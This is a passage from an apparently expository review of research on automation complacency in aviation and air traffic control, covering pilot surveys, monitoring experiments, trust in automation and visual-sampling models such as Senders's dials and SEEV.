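The analysis also identified a set of attitudes that Hutchins and colleagues labelled "automation as magic", after a word pilots had used in interviews. Pilots who scored high on it said automation helped them stay ahead of the aircraft, but also surprised them and had modes they did not understand. This combination is worrying for monitoring, because someone who relies on a system without knowing how it works has little idea when to expect trouble. These attitudes were less common among pilots with more hours on automated aircraft.

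### What pilots' opinions are evidence of

The answers closely matched those Wiener had collected a decade earlier, even though his pilots worked for a different airline and had less than half as much experience with automation. The surveys may have agreed because both found stable facts about automated cockpits. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, an unfinished follow-up from Hutchins's laboratory, suggests instead that pilots share a set of beliefs about automation and draw on them when they answer.

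The evidence came from interviews with pilots at an airline who were about to train on the Airbus A320. Some had flown automated aircraft before and others had not, but both groups raised the same concerns, so these cannot have come only from experience with automated aircraft. The pilots expected the aircraft to do everything, which would make flying easier but erode their skills and make it harder to go back to older types.

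The researchers then used the interviews to predict the pattern of answers to the earlier survey. They expected answers to form a single peak where the shared beliefs agreed, and two peaks where they conflicted. They counted nine of their ten predictions as correct, which someone guessing between two equally likely patterns would manage only about 1% of the time. But the interviews are better evidence than this score, because the researchers had already seen the survey results and counted a "slightly" two-peaked pattern as a success for a two-peaked prediction. They also excluded a statement about making fewer errors in automated aircraft, for which they had expected a spread of opinion but found most answers near neutral.

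Pilots may pick up such beliefs from articles written for them. In *Coping with High-tech Cockpit Complacency*, King (1992) attributed complacency to too much experience, training and knowledge, almost exactly the account in Wiener's 1981 seminar paper. King, an aviation consultant who had been a corporate chief pilot for more than three decades, also thought that quieter cockpits and slightly wider seats made complacency more likely. He offered no data. If a pilot read the article and then told a researcher that comfort causes complacency, it would look like independent confirmation.

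Surveys still show that many pilots worry about automation, and they identify features that confuse people, which a designer or trainer can then examine. They are much weaker evidence of how often pilots check their instruments. Like voluntary incident reports, they miss the lapses that pilots never noticed, and pilots may not want to admit the ones they did notice. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* concludes that anyone who wants to know how pilots use automation has to watch them on regular airline flights.

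Asking pilots how often they do specific things leaves less room for general opinion than asking them what causes accidents. Bhana (2010), in *By the Book*, used incident reports to divide automation complacency into four subcategories, one of which was distraction, and then asked pilots at an American airline how often they behaved in particular ways. Their answers still depended on memory and candour, and the sample was 4.5% of the airline's pilots.

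### Rating scales for complacency potential

Psychologists have also tried to measure complacency potential, a person's tendency to monitor an automated system less closely, which may or may not show in behaviour. Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published the best-known questionnaire, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, in 1993. Most of its 20 items are about how far people trust and rely on familiar automation, such as cash machines and cruise control. A high score means a favourable attitude to automation, and the researchers proposed that high scorers would monitor it less closely.

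Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this by comparing people's scores with how well they detected automation failures in a laboratory task. The researchers divided people into two groups at the median score and found a correlation only among the high scorers. In that group the correlation was −.42, so people with higher scores tended to catch fewer failures. Squaring the correlation shows that scores accounted for roughly 18% of the group's variation in detection.

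Dividing the sample at the median weakens the evidence because each group is small and the researchers have two chances to find a significant correlation. In a hypothetical study with 24 people in each half, a correlation of −.42 among the high scorers would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.70 to −.02. A correlation of −.10 among the low scorers would have an interval from about −.48 to .32. Only the first would be statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that the true correlation could easily be the same in both halves. A better analysis would include everyone and test whether the relationship between score and detection changes as scores rise. It would also avoid treating people with nearly identical scores as different types because they fall on opposite sides of the median.

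Stephanie Merritt and colleagues published a replacement questionnaire in 2019, partly because researchers' understanding of complacency had changed since 1993. They tried ten new items on 475 people online, and the answers fell into two groups. One concerned using automation to lighten a heavy workload, and the other how closely a person thinks automation needs monitoring. These items are more closely related to monitoring behaviour than questions about cash machines are, but the grouping does not show that people with high scores monitor less. To test that, researchers have to give people the questionnaire and then watch them supervise a machine that sometimes fails.

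### Self-confidence and monitoring

In *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002), Lawrence Prinzel of NASA's Langley Research Center studied another trait, self-efficacy, which is a person's confidence in their ability to do a particular task. Earlier research suggested that operators let a machine take over when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Prinzel therefore expected people with little confidence in their own monitoring to rely on the automation and miss more of its failures.

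Prinzel's 30 participants spent half an hour watching pairs of lines on a screen, looking for slightly longer ones, and then rated how confident they were at the task. He split them at the median rating into a more confident and a less confident group, which had done equally well. A week later they began four half-hour sessions on a simplified flight simulation. They kept a moving circle centred with a joystick, managed fuel levels and supervised an automated system that corrected faults on four engine gauges. When the automation missed a fault, they had ten seconds to spot it and press a key.

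Prinzel scored the monitoring on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more confident group averaged .89 and the less confident group .74. By his formula, someone who never raised a false alarm would score .89 by catching about 78% of the faults the automation missed, and .74 by catching just under half. The less confident group did worst when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and significantly better when it rose and fell every ten minutes.

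Confidence also had a drawback. Participants could hand the joystick task to the automation when it became difficult, and 87% of the less confident group did so. Nobody in the more confident group did, and that group rated its workload higher. Prinzel wrote that confidence seemed to protect people from complacency but kept them from using help. He also wrote that the less confident group performed better under high workload, but he reports no test of that claim in his results section.

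Matching the groups on the line-watching task makes this a better test than a survey, because the difference in monitoring is less likely to reflect a difference in skill. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. Prinzel's test statistic implies that the groups' averages were nearly six standard deviations apart, so their scores would hardly have overlapped. By comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by about two standard deviations. It would be remarkable for a confidence questionnaire to separate people so cleanly, especially when those near the median had almost the same confidence. Other researchers would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on its size.

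The participants also had far less experience than airline pilots. None had more than 110 flight hours, 20 were still working towards a private licence, and four qualified for the study mainly through experience with Microsoft Flight Simulator. Prinzel himself called for a study of working pilots. A captain's confidence comes from thousands of flights on which the automation nearly always worked, so it could affect monitoring quite differently from a student's.

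### Where airline pilots look

Studies of qualified pilots have concentrated on whether crews know what the automation is doing. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together simulator studies, surveys and incident data. They found that crews usually discovered they had misunderstood the automation when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays that show the automation's state. They paraphrased one pilot as saying that changes can creep in unless you stare at the system.

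Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots for *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). Each pilot flew a demanding scenario of about an hour in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as airspeed and altitude, far more than at the displays showing how the automation was set up. They often failed to verify modes they had selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode on its own.

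This way of looking makes some sense because airspeed and altitude show whether the aircraft is flying safely, whatever the automation is doing. Looking at them in time would have saved the crews of Eastern 401 and Asiana 214. The drawback is that pilots discover mode errors later. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute with the wrong mode engaged will be 500 feet too high 15 seconds after it passes its assigned altitude. A pilot who relies on the altimeter may notice the mistake only as the aircraft climbs past that altitude, when reading the mode display earlier would have allowed a correction in time.

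Some pilots looked at a mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour, so counting their glances would overstate how well they were checking, as it would on the *Royal Majesty*. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens attributed the failures partly to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see, and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of the modes. Either problem could cause these failures even in pilots who do not trust the automation too much. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced pilots monitor the mode displays poorly, but weaker evidence that complacency is the reason.

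### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler looked for the state of mind more directly in *Thoughts in Flight* (2014). They had 18 airline pilots fly a 747-400 simulator using two levels of automation, and occasionally asked them mid-flight what they were thinking about. The pilots classed each thought as being about the task at hand, the flight more broadly (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated.

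At the higher level of automation, pilots' thoughts about the task at hand fell from 50% to 27%, and broader thoughts about the flight rose from 29% to 56%. By subtraction, unrelated thoughts made up about 21% at the lower level and 17% at the higher one, so more automation did not make the pilots' minds wander more. They did much of what designers had hoped and used the freed time to think ahead.

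The pilots' minds wandered more when the flight seemed to be going well. Unrelated thoughts made up 21% of their thoughts when the flight was going to plan, compared with 7% when they were performing badly. The figure was highest, at 25%, when they were not interacting with the automation. Trouble brought their attention back, but this can only happen once a pilot knows there is trouble. When a failure gives no obvious sign, like the loss of altitude hold on Eastern 401, the flight still seems to be going to plan.

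The method still relies on self-report, and pilots may be reluctant to admit to unrelated thoughts. But they report only on the previous few seconds, which they can remember far better than their habits over a career. The results also do not show that unrelated thoughts led anyone to miss an instrument, since a pilot can have such thoughts between two adequate checks of the altimeter.

### Comparing reports with behaviour

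Pilots' reports of confusion match their behaviour fairly well. Many say that the automation surprises them, and pilots in simulators do miss or misunderstand mode changes. Their reports of checking the instruments match less well. Hutchins and colleagues' survey respondents leaned towards agreeing that they always consulted the mode annunciator, but when Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked pilots' eyes in a simulator, the pilots often failed to verify their mode selections. The comparison is rough, because the two groups flew different aircraft and the simulator scenario was harder than a normal flight.

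Wiener's crews were divided over whether automation reduced their workload. *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* reports a simulator study that compared airline crews on two versions of the same aircraft, the traditional DC-9 and the more automated MD-88. Differences in performance were generally small, but all favoured the DC-9, whose crews also rated their workload lower. The doubts of Wiener's pilots therefore had some basis in what happens in the cockpit, even if pilots also pick up such doubts from one another.

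To test whether pilots check the mode display as often as they report, researchers could ask a group how often they check it and then track their eyes on ordinary flights. Pilots who overestimated their checking would need to see the recordings, because reminding them to do something they believe they already do is unlikely to change much.

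## Experiments on monitoring an automated system

In a laboratory, researchers choose when the automation fails, so they know what there was to notice and can count how many people noticed it. They can also repeat the session with one thing changed, which investigators of the Eastern 401 crash could not do. But sessions are short, and participants usually have far less practice than an airline crew.

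### A radar screen with a fallible aid

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning computer aids to warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, expected people to become dependent on such an aid and tested this on 40 students. Each student spent two hours at a console that resembled a radar unit, watching 16 aircraft move along two flight paths. The hard part was noticing when two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which meant repeatedly comparing their labels.

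Half the students worked unaided. The others had a computer that announced these pairs, but the researchers warned them that it would miss a few and that they were its backup. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs in each session, one in the first half-hour and one near the end, so it was about 92% reliable. Each pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds. Thackray and Touchstone compared how the two groups handled the pairs that the aid missed.

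| | Unaided students | Students with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the early pair | 14.1 seconds | 28.2 seconds |
| Average time to notice the late pair | 23.9 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Pairs noticed, out of 40 | 36 | 35 |

The students with the aid noticed almost as many pairs as those without it. They took twice as long to notice the early pair, but the difference in time was not significant by the end, when Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aid to do the most harm. The researchers concluded that the experiment gave no evidence that the aid reduced alertness or detection.

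Some studies, though not all, have found that people handle an automated system's first failure worse than later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. The slow response to the early pair resembles this effect, but the students with the aid hardly improved between the two failures. The gap between the groups closed mainly because the unaided students became slower, probably from fatigue.

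The similar detection rates are weak evidence that the aid did no harm. Everyone noticed the early pair, while 15 of 20 students noticed the late pair with the aid and 16 of 20 without it. With groups this small, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 31 percentage points worse with the aid to 21 points better. Thackray and Touchstone were also cautious, suggesting that the students had stayed alert because they took their role as backup seriously, and noting that real systems would fail much more rarely.

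The aid helped students overall, even if it did make them slower to notice what it missed. When it announced a pair, they located the two aircraft in an average of 6.6 seconds. Their average over all 24 pairs, including the two it missed, was about 8 seconds, compared with about 25 seconds for the unaided students. Automation can therefore help more than complacency harms, unless the few events the automation misses are much more dangerous than the rest.

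### Three tasks at once

The students at the radar console watched only one display, but pilots usually have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh therefore had people supervise automation while doing two other tasks (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the same experiment, describes the method in detail.

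The 24 participants, none of them pilots, did three tasks shown side by side on one screen: the joystick task, the fuel task and supervising automated engine gauges. Prinzel later used the same tasks in his study of self-confidence.

The pointer on each gauge normally hovered around the middle. When a fault occurred, it began to hover off-centre. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant did not respond in time, the computer reset the gauge. Participants got feedback when they correctly reported a fault, but not when they missed one.

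Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For some participants the automation always caught 14 (87.5%), and for others it always caught nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the lower level as 52%, which is impossible with 16 faults. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, a later review by Singh, Singh and colleagues, one of whom worked on the original experiment, confirms 56.25%.

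The researchers expected people to monitor automation less well when its reliability was constant. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first meet it, and that the attitude hardens each time the device behaves the same way. Automation whose reliability varied should prevent this. Before the test, they told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also to watch for faults that the automation missed.

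Parasuraman and Manzey report that, overall, people caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but did in every later ten-minute period of the two-hour experiment. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The participants who had worked with constant reliability then improved, but still did worse than the others.

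Practice does not explain why the participants with variable automation caught more failures, since both conditions averaged four and a half automation failures every ten minutes. Nor did these participants neglect their other work, since both groups did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks. This suggests that the participants with constant automation could have monitored the gauges better with little loss on the other tasks.

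In a second experiment, 16 people supervised the engine gauges as their only task. They caught nearly all the failures, whether reliability was constant or variable.

### Why attention matters, and what the experiment left open

The comparison suggests that people miss failures when they have to monitor reliable automation alongside other work, and that trust matters mainly by affecting how they divide their attention. With three tasks on the screen, people had to take attention from the joystick or the fuel whenever they looked at the gauges. People with only the gauges to watch had no such conflict and kept checking them, so trust in the automation was apparently not enough to make people stop.

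This result differs from the common picture of a complacent operator as someone with too little to do. Wiener and Curry had listed boredom and complacency together as hazards of automation, but Singh and colleagues note that the 1993 paper treated complacency as distinct from boredom and low workload. The result may also explain why Thackray and Touchstone found so little, since their students had only one display. But those students also had fewer failures to catch and much longer to notice each one, so the number of tasks is only one possible reason.

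In the first experiment, detection did not differ significantly between the two constant reliability levels. This is puzzling because the less reliable automation failed seven times in ten minutes, which should have made participants suspicious. But they may not have known how often it failed. Someone who caught a third of its failures would see the computer correct nine faults and miss about two, so the automation would seem about 80% reliable when it was really 56%. Missing a failure also means missing evidence that would encourage closer checking. The comparison was also weak, with only about six people at each constant level.

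The instructions may explain some of the misses, because a participant who seldom looked at the gauges was partly doing what the researchers had asked. The 33% might have been higher if the researchers had told people that all three tasks mattered equally. But the instructions cannot explain the difference between the conditions, because everyone received the same ones.

A larger gap is that the researchers counted the failures people caught but did not record where they looked. Suppose people glance at the gauges at random moments and always recognise a fault when they see one. To catch 33% of faults that last ten seconds, they would have to glance about once every 25 seconds, and to catch 82%, about once every six seconds. But people who glanced every six seconds and had only a one-in-four chance of recognising a fault at each glance would also catch about a third of them. The detection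 rates therefore cannot show whether people rarely looked or looked without noticing the fault. People who rarely look need a reason to look more often, while those who look without noticing need gauges that make faults more obvious.

### Rarer failures

The automation in the 1993 experiment failed between two and seven times every ten minutes, and no airline would use equipment that unreliable. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes several studies that answered this objection and others. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a session. People still missed the failure more often when they had other tasks and when it came late in the session rather than early.

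May and colleagues (1993) varied the automation's reliability and found that people caught more of its failures when it was less reliable. But even at the lowest reliability, they caught fewer faults than people who monitored the gauges without automation. So people seem to relax their checking somewhat even when automation is plainly poor.

*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) reports two experiments with automation whose reliability was closer to that of real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching an automated display for failures. In the second experiment, only one failure occurred over three sessions. High reliability severely impaired participants' monitoring, which kept getting worse as they gained experience with the system. They also did worse when the monitoring task required more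 thought.

The effect of experience matters for aviation because airline captains have far more of it than the participants did. If monitoring keeps declining over a few laboratory sessions, short experiments may underestimate the problem. But the decline could also level off, or airline training and procedures could prevent it, and laboratory experiments on students cannot show which happens over a career.

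Experiments with rare failures are more realistic, but they give less precise results. If each person has only one failure to catch, each contributes a single yes or no. If half of a group of 20 catch the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. Researchers therefore need large groups to measure the effect of automation that rarely fails, which is the kind that matters most.

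In a larger study, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants supervised several automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They caught roughly the same share of failures whatever the display's reliability, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly evenly between the displays.

Reliability had little effect on where people looked, and correspondingly little on what they caught. This even division of attention may explain the difference from the earlier studies. When all the automation in an experiment has the same reliability, people can get used to checking it at a certain rate. With three displays side by side, they may have looked at each in turn, or they may not have worked out which was the least reliable.

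Workload mattered more, and participants caught fewer failures when it was high, which agrees with the 1993 experiment. They also overlooked about two and a half times as many of the automation's misses as of its false alarms. After a false alarm, a person only has to check whether the alarm is right, but nothing prompts them to look when the automation misses something, so they may make an omission error.

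### How the conjecture about intermediate reliability fared

Wiener and Curry had suspected that equipment of intermediate reliability would be the most insidious. If that means people are worst at catching its failures, these experiments do not support it. Detection did not differ significantly between the two constant levels in the 1993 experiment, and it changed little across the three displays in the 2019 study. Where reliability made a clear difference, as in the studies by May and colleagues and by Bailey, people did worst with the most reliable automation.

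The conjecture could still be right about the total number of missed failures, and the 1993 figures allow a rough check. There were seven failures every ten minutes at 56.25% reliability and two at 87.5%. If people missed 67% of them at both levels, they missed 4.7 every ten minutes with the poorer automation and 1.3 with the better. They would miss more in total with the better automation only if they were more than three and a half times as likely to miss each failure.

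So within this range, more reliable automation was probably safer. A full test would also need automation that usually fails and automation that almost never does. No single experiment described here covers that whole range, and testing the upper end would take a very long time. At 16 faults every ten minutes, automation that handles 99.9% of them correctly would miss about one every ten hours.

### Looking without noticing

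In the 1993 experiment, people had to watch the joystick task most of the time, so they may have missed faults because the engine gauges were at the edge of their vision. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this by moving the gauges to the centre of the screen, and people still missed failures when the automation's reliability was constant. The researchers concluded that the problem was a failure of attention and had little to do with where people were looking.

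That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows, because moving a gauge to the centre does not guarantee that anyone looks at it. Duley and colleagues (1997) ran a stronger test by superimposing the gauges on the joystick task, so that anyone following the circle also had the gauges in view. People still missed the failures. They could hardly have been looking elsewhere the whole time. It seems more likely that they saw the gauges without taking in what the pointers showed, much as some of the 747 pilots in Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens's eye-tracking study looked at a mode display without working out what it meant.

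Putting important information in front of the pilot's eyes is therefore not enough to solve the problem. Head-up displays, which project flight information onto a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, let the pilot look from one thing to another faster. But this evidence suggests they would not ensure that a pilot concentrating on one reading noticed a change in another.

Eye tracking can help distinguish people who don't look often enough from people who look without noticing. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* takes this approach to people supervising automation. It treats disengagement from the task and reduced vigilance as different states with different patterns of eye movement. The distinction matters because someone who has turned to other work and someone whose alertness has faded may miss the same failure.

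A computer can also help people notice problems by highlighting where they should look, but the highlighting can itself fail. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control. One form of automation highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict, and a second took over more of the controller's task. The highlighting could help people when only the more advanced automation failed. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on it to show them where to look.

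The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a similar problem, because most of their checks depended on the GPS receiver that had failed. A second automated system is a good safeguard if it fails at different times from the first. If both can miss the same event, the second system may encourage people to stop looking for such events themselves.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Most of these experiments used students or other people without professional experience, who might be easily overwhelmed by three unfamiliar tasks. Singh and colleagues describe a follow-up in which pilots performed the same tasks and monitored the automation about as inefficiently as the non-pilots had. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that pilots in a flight task missed more engine malfunctions when they had an automated system that announced engine problems than when they monitored the engines themselves.

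Pilots' experience may help them less in such experiments than in a cockpit, because a simplified screen with a joystick and four gauges is nearly as new to them as it is to students. The studies show that being a pilot does not, in general, protect someone from missing failures, but they are weaker evidence about how often pilots would miss failures on an aircraft they know well.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) used a more realistic task, asking experienced air traffic controllers to manage simulated traffic with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. But when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than controllers working without the aid. Those who failed to detect the conflict had looked less at the radar display, where they could have seen it developing.

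This is close to the situation that Thackray and Touchstone studied, but here the harm they had looked for appeared clearly. The controllers had other duties besides searching for conflicts, so the difference in results fits the idea that automation does most harm when tasks compete for attention. The study also fills part of the gap left by the 1993 experiment, because it links a missed failure to a change in where people looked. Taken with the study of superimposed gauges, it suggests that people can miss failures both by looking too little and by looking without noticing.

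Several laboratory studies suggested that when automation does more of a task, normal performance improves but people are less able to cope when the automation fails. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) looked for this trade-off in a realistic setting, with professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator, and did not find it. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2020) replied that a result that is not statistically significant neither confirms nor disproves the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that there was no logical reason to treat such results as uninformative, especially if the trade-off was supposed to be large.

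Both sides have a point, because whether a small study detects an effect depends on how large the effect is. A study with few professionals could easily miss a modest drop in detection, as the one with 20 students in each group could have, but it would be much less likely to miss a fall from 82% to 33%. If the effect in real work were as large as in the best-known laboratory experiment, realistic studies should find it fairly consistently. If they find it only sometimes, it is probably smaller among professionals or depends on particular conditions, such as heavy traffic.

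### Does trust explain missed failures?

Accounts of complacency usually assume that people check automation less because they trust it. In support of this, Bailey found that people trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, and that those who reported more trust monitored it less well.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tested the assumption while repeating the 1993 experiment with eye tracking. They confirmed that people caught fewer failures when reliability stayed constant, which makes that result more credible. But participants' stated trust in the automation was only weakly related to how they monitored it. Stephanie Merritt and colleagues found something similar in 2015. They varied the automation's reliability between 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and how closely people's trust followed these changes had little to do with how many failures they caught.

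An influential older result has also become less certain. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996) had people run a simulated pasteurising plant and reported that participants monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. An online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, has an entry for the study, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. The entry lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Lee and colleagues (2021), and classes it as failed because the pattern of results did not match the original. The study had many findings and the entry gives a single verdict for all of them, so the verdict casts doubt on the link between trust and monitoring but does not disprove it.

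Even a strong correlation between trust and poor monitoring would be hard to interpret. Reliable automation gives people good reason to trust it and fewer failures to practise on, so trust and poor monitoring could rise together without one causing the other. Poor monitoring could also increase trust, because someone who catches one failure has less reason to distrust the automation than someone who catches five, even if it failed equally often for both.

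A better test would change people's trust without changing the automation. Researchers could give all participants the same system, tell half of them it was excellent and the other half it was mediocre, and record where they looked. If those told it was excellent looked at the gauges less and missed more failures, trust would be at least part of the cause.

People may judge their own monitoring no more reliably than they rate the automation. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a driving experiment at Macquarie University in Australia. People supervising an automated car recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving, but overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. The experiment measured how quickly people recognised dangers on the road, not whether they caught failures of the automation, but both depend on watching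 closely while a machine does the work.

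## How much checking is enough

In the 1993 experiment, people who supervised automation of constant reliability missed two-thirds of its failures. A count of missed failures can't show whether they were complacent, because that depends on how often they should have checked. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000, and Moray returned to it in 2003. Someone with several tasks has to divide limited attention among them, so a sensible person will rarely check a machine that rarely fails, and will sometimes miss a failure.

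Moray and Inagaki proposed comparing how often people check with an optimum. A person who checks less often than the optimum is complacent, one who checks more often is sceptical, and one who checks at the optimum is eutactic. A eutactic person can still miss failures. If someone's other tasks leave time to look at the engine gauges only once every 30 seconds, they will miss a fault that shows for ten seconds two times out of three, the same rate at which people missed such faults in the 1993 experiment.

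The objection does not explain why people caught far more failures when reliability varied, since the automation failed equally often on average in both conditions. The two groups can hardly both have been checking at the optimal rate, but the group that caught more failures may have been sceptical (checking more than the optimum) and the other eutactic (checking at the optimum). To tell, researchers need a figure for the optimal rate, and Moray and Inagaki took theirs from a theorem in communications engineering.

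### Senders's dials

Engineers can treat a fluctuating signal as a sum of regular waves. The frequency of the fastest wave is the signal's bandwidth, W. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, reconstructing the signal from separate readings requires at least 2W readings per second. If a pointer swings back and forth once every ten seconds, someone who looks every ten seconds finds it in the same place each time and may think it is not moving. To follow it, that person has to look at least every five seconds.

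The psychologist John Senders tested whether people follow this rule in an experiment published in 1964. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes the experiment in detail. For an hour a day over 30 days, five undergraduates watched four dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold, while a camera filmed their eyes. The pointers moved at random, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz (cycles per second). The number of looks per second at each dial was very close to 0.05 + 2.44W. The slope of 2.44 was not far above the 2 that the theorem requires.

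Senders then gave six dials to five high school students, who had at least ten hours of training. The relationship was again almost perfectly linear, but much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. The table compares the theorem's rates with those from the two formulas for the slowest and fastest dials.

| Dial | Looks per minute required by the theorem | Looks per minute by Senders's formulas |
|---|---|---|
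| Slowest of four (0.08 Hz) | 10 | 15 |
| Fastest of four (0.64 Hz) | 77 | 97 |
| Slowest of six (0.03 Hz) | 4 | 12 |
| Fastest of six (0.48 Hz) | 58 | 28 |

By this standard, the students with six dials were sceptical about the slowest dial and complacent about the fastest one, but neither word fits well. Senders suggested that they went back to the slow dials because they had forgotten the readings, which is a sensible reason to look again. They may also have seen how fast each pointer was moving, not just where it was. Each look would then provide twice as much information, and the required rate would fall from 2W to W. For the fastest dial that is 29 looks a minute, almost exactly what the students managed. So the same behaviour counts as complacent or eutactic depending on how much a person can take in at a glance. But as Eisma and colleagues point out, seeing a pointer's speed cannot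 explain why the results for four dials and six dials differed.

### Why the theorem is hard to apply elsewhere

The theorem gives the rate needed to reconstruct a signal completely, but Senders's students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a threshold. They therefore needed to check a pointer near the threshold again sooner than one far from it. Senders doubted that people looked at fixed intervals. In *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, Eisma, Hancock and de Winter review three models from his thesis, including a conditional one in which the next look depends on what the last one revealed. Senders could not test that model because 1960s equipment could not record eye and pointer movements in sync.

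The 2018 study did so with 86 students, who each watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. Overall, the results closely resembled those of Senders. But the students were more likely to look at a dial at some pointer positions and speeds than at others, so they were not simply looking at regular intervals. They also followed the theorem more closely when the fastest dials were in the middle of the panel, where their eyes had less far to travel.

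Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested whether people use peripheral vision to notice when a dial's pointer is moving quickly and then look at it. In half the trials, 33 students could see only a small circle around the point they were looking at, slightly larger than one dial. Without peripheral vision, they no longer divided their attention effectively among the dials. This complicates any standard based on counting looks, because a person who seldom looks directly at a moving pointer may still be tracking it. Peripheral vision would help less with a steady display, such as a word naming the autopilot's mode.

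Such a word also has no useful bandwidth, because an abrupt switch from one mode to another has no highest frequency. The theorem therefore gives no finite rate at which to check it. A designer could base a rate on an estimate of how often modes change, but that would be a different standard. The theorem also doesn't account for consequences. Two dials with the same bandwidth need the same number of looks, even if one shows cabin temperature and the other altitude.

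### Adding the cost of a miss

Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray suggested that the pilots might instead have been looking at whichever instruments moved fastest. Fitts's team had not recorded the instrument readings, so nobody could check. The difference matters for setting a standard, because pilots' habits are a guide to what is important only if the first explanation is right.

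A model by Jaime Carbonell combined both considerations. In the model, looking at one instrument postpones looking at the others, any of which might pass a safe limit in the meantime. The risk from each instrument is the probability that it has passed its limit multiplied by how serious that would be. This probability grows with time since the last look. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk. Carbonell and colleagues found experimental support for the model, but few researchers have used it since.

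Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed a more widely used model, known as SEEV after its four terms:

- **Salience** is how much something stands out from its background.
- **Effort** is how far the eyes or head must move to see it.
- **Expectancy** is how often the viewer expects something to change there, which corresponds to Senders's bandwidth.
- **Value** is how important it is to notice a change, or how much it would cost to miss one.

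People are more likely to look at something as its salience, expectancy and value rise, and less likely as the effort of looking rises. The model has considerable experimental support. In three small experiments by Michael Fleetwood, for example, how long people looked at a dial depended on its bandwidth, the points they could earn from it, whether it flashed, and whether they had to wait to see it.

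The model explains how people can pay less attention to reliable automation without becoming careless. As failures become rarer, expectancy falls, and people look less often even if they still think a failure would be serious. Attention also depends on design. The letters that marked the switch to dead reckoning on the *Royal Majesty* had little salience, although they were important to the ship's safety.

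But SEEV mainly describes where people look, and a good standard would use only part of it. Expectancy and value are reasons to look at something, but salience often isn't, since a flashing light may be trivial. Effort is sometimes a valid reason not to look, because turning to a distant display takes time from other tasks. A standard also requires someone to decide how much each missed event matters.

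Researchers have tried to calculate good strategies for dividing attention while driving, which is more complicated than watching dials. Jokinen et al. (2021), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, treat switching between the road and another task as a choice under uncertainty, in which drivers consider the probable consequences of looking away. They cite an earlier model by Walter Wierwille, in which drivers keep most glances away from the road between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, depending on the traffic. This kind of approach can account for the limits of human vision, which the sampling theorem does not, but it still needs assumptions about what drivers are trying to achieve.

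### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how an optimum depends on reliability. The numbers are invented. Suppose that each check of a machine costs c, that failures arrive at random at a rate of r per hour, and that an unnoticed failure costs L per hour until the next check reveals it. If a person checks every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so failures cost rLT/2 per hour. The total is:

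cost per hour = c/T + rLT/2

Checking more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c/(rL))

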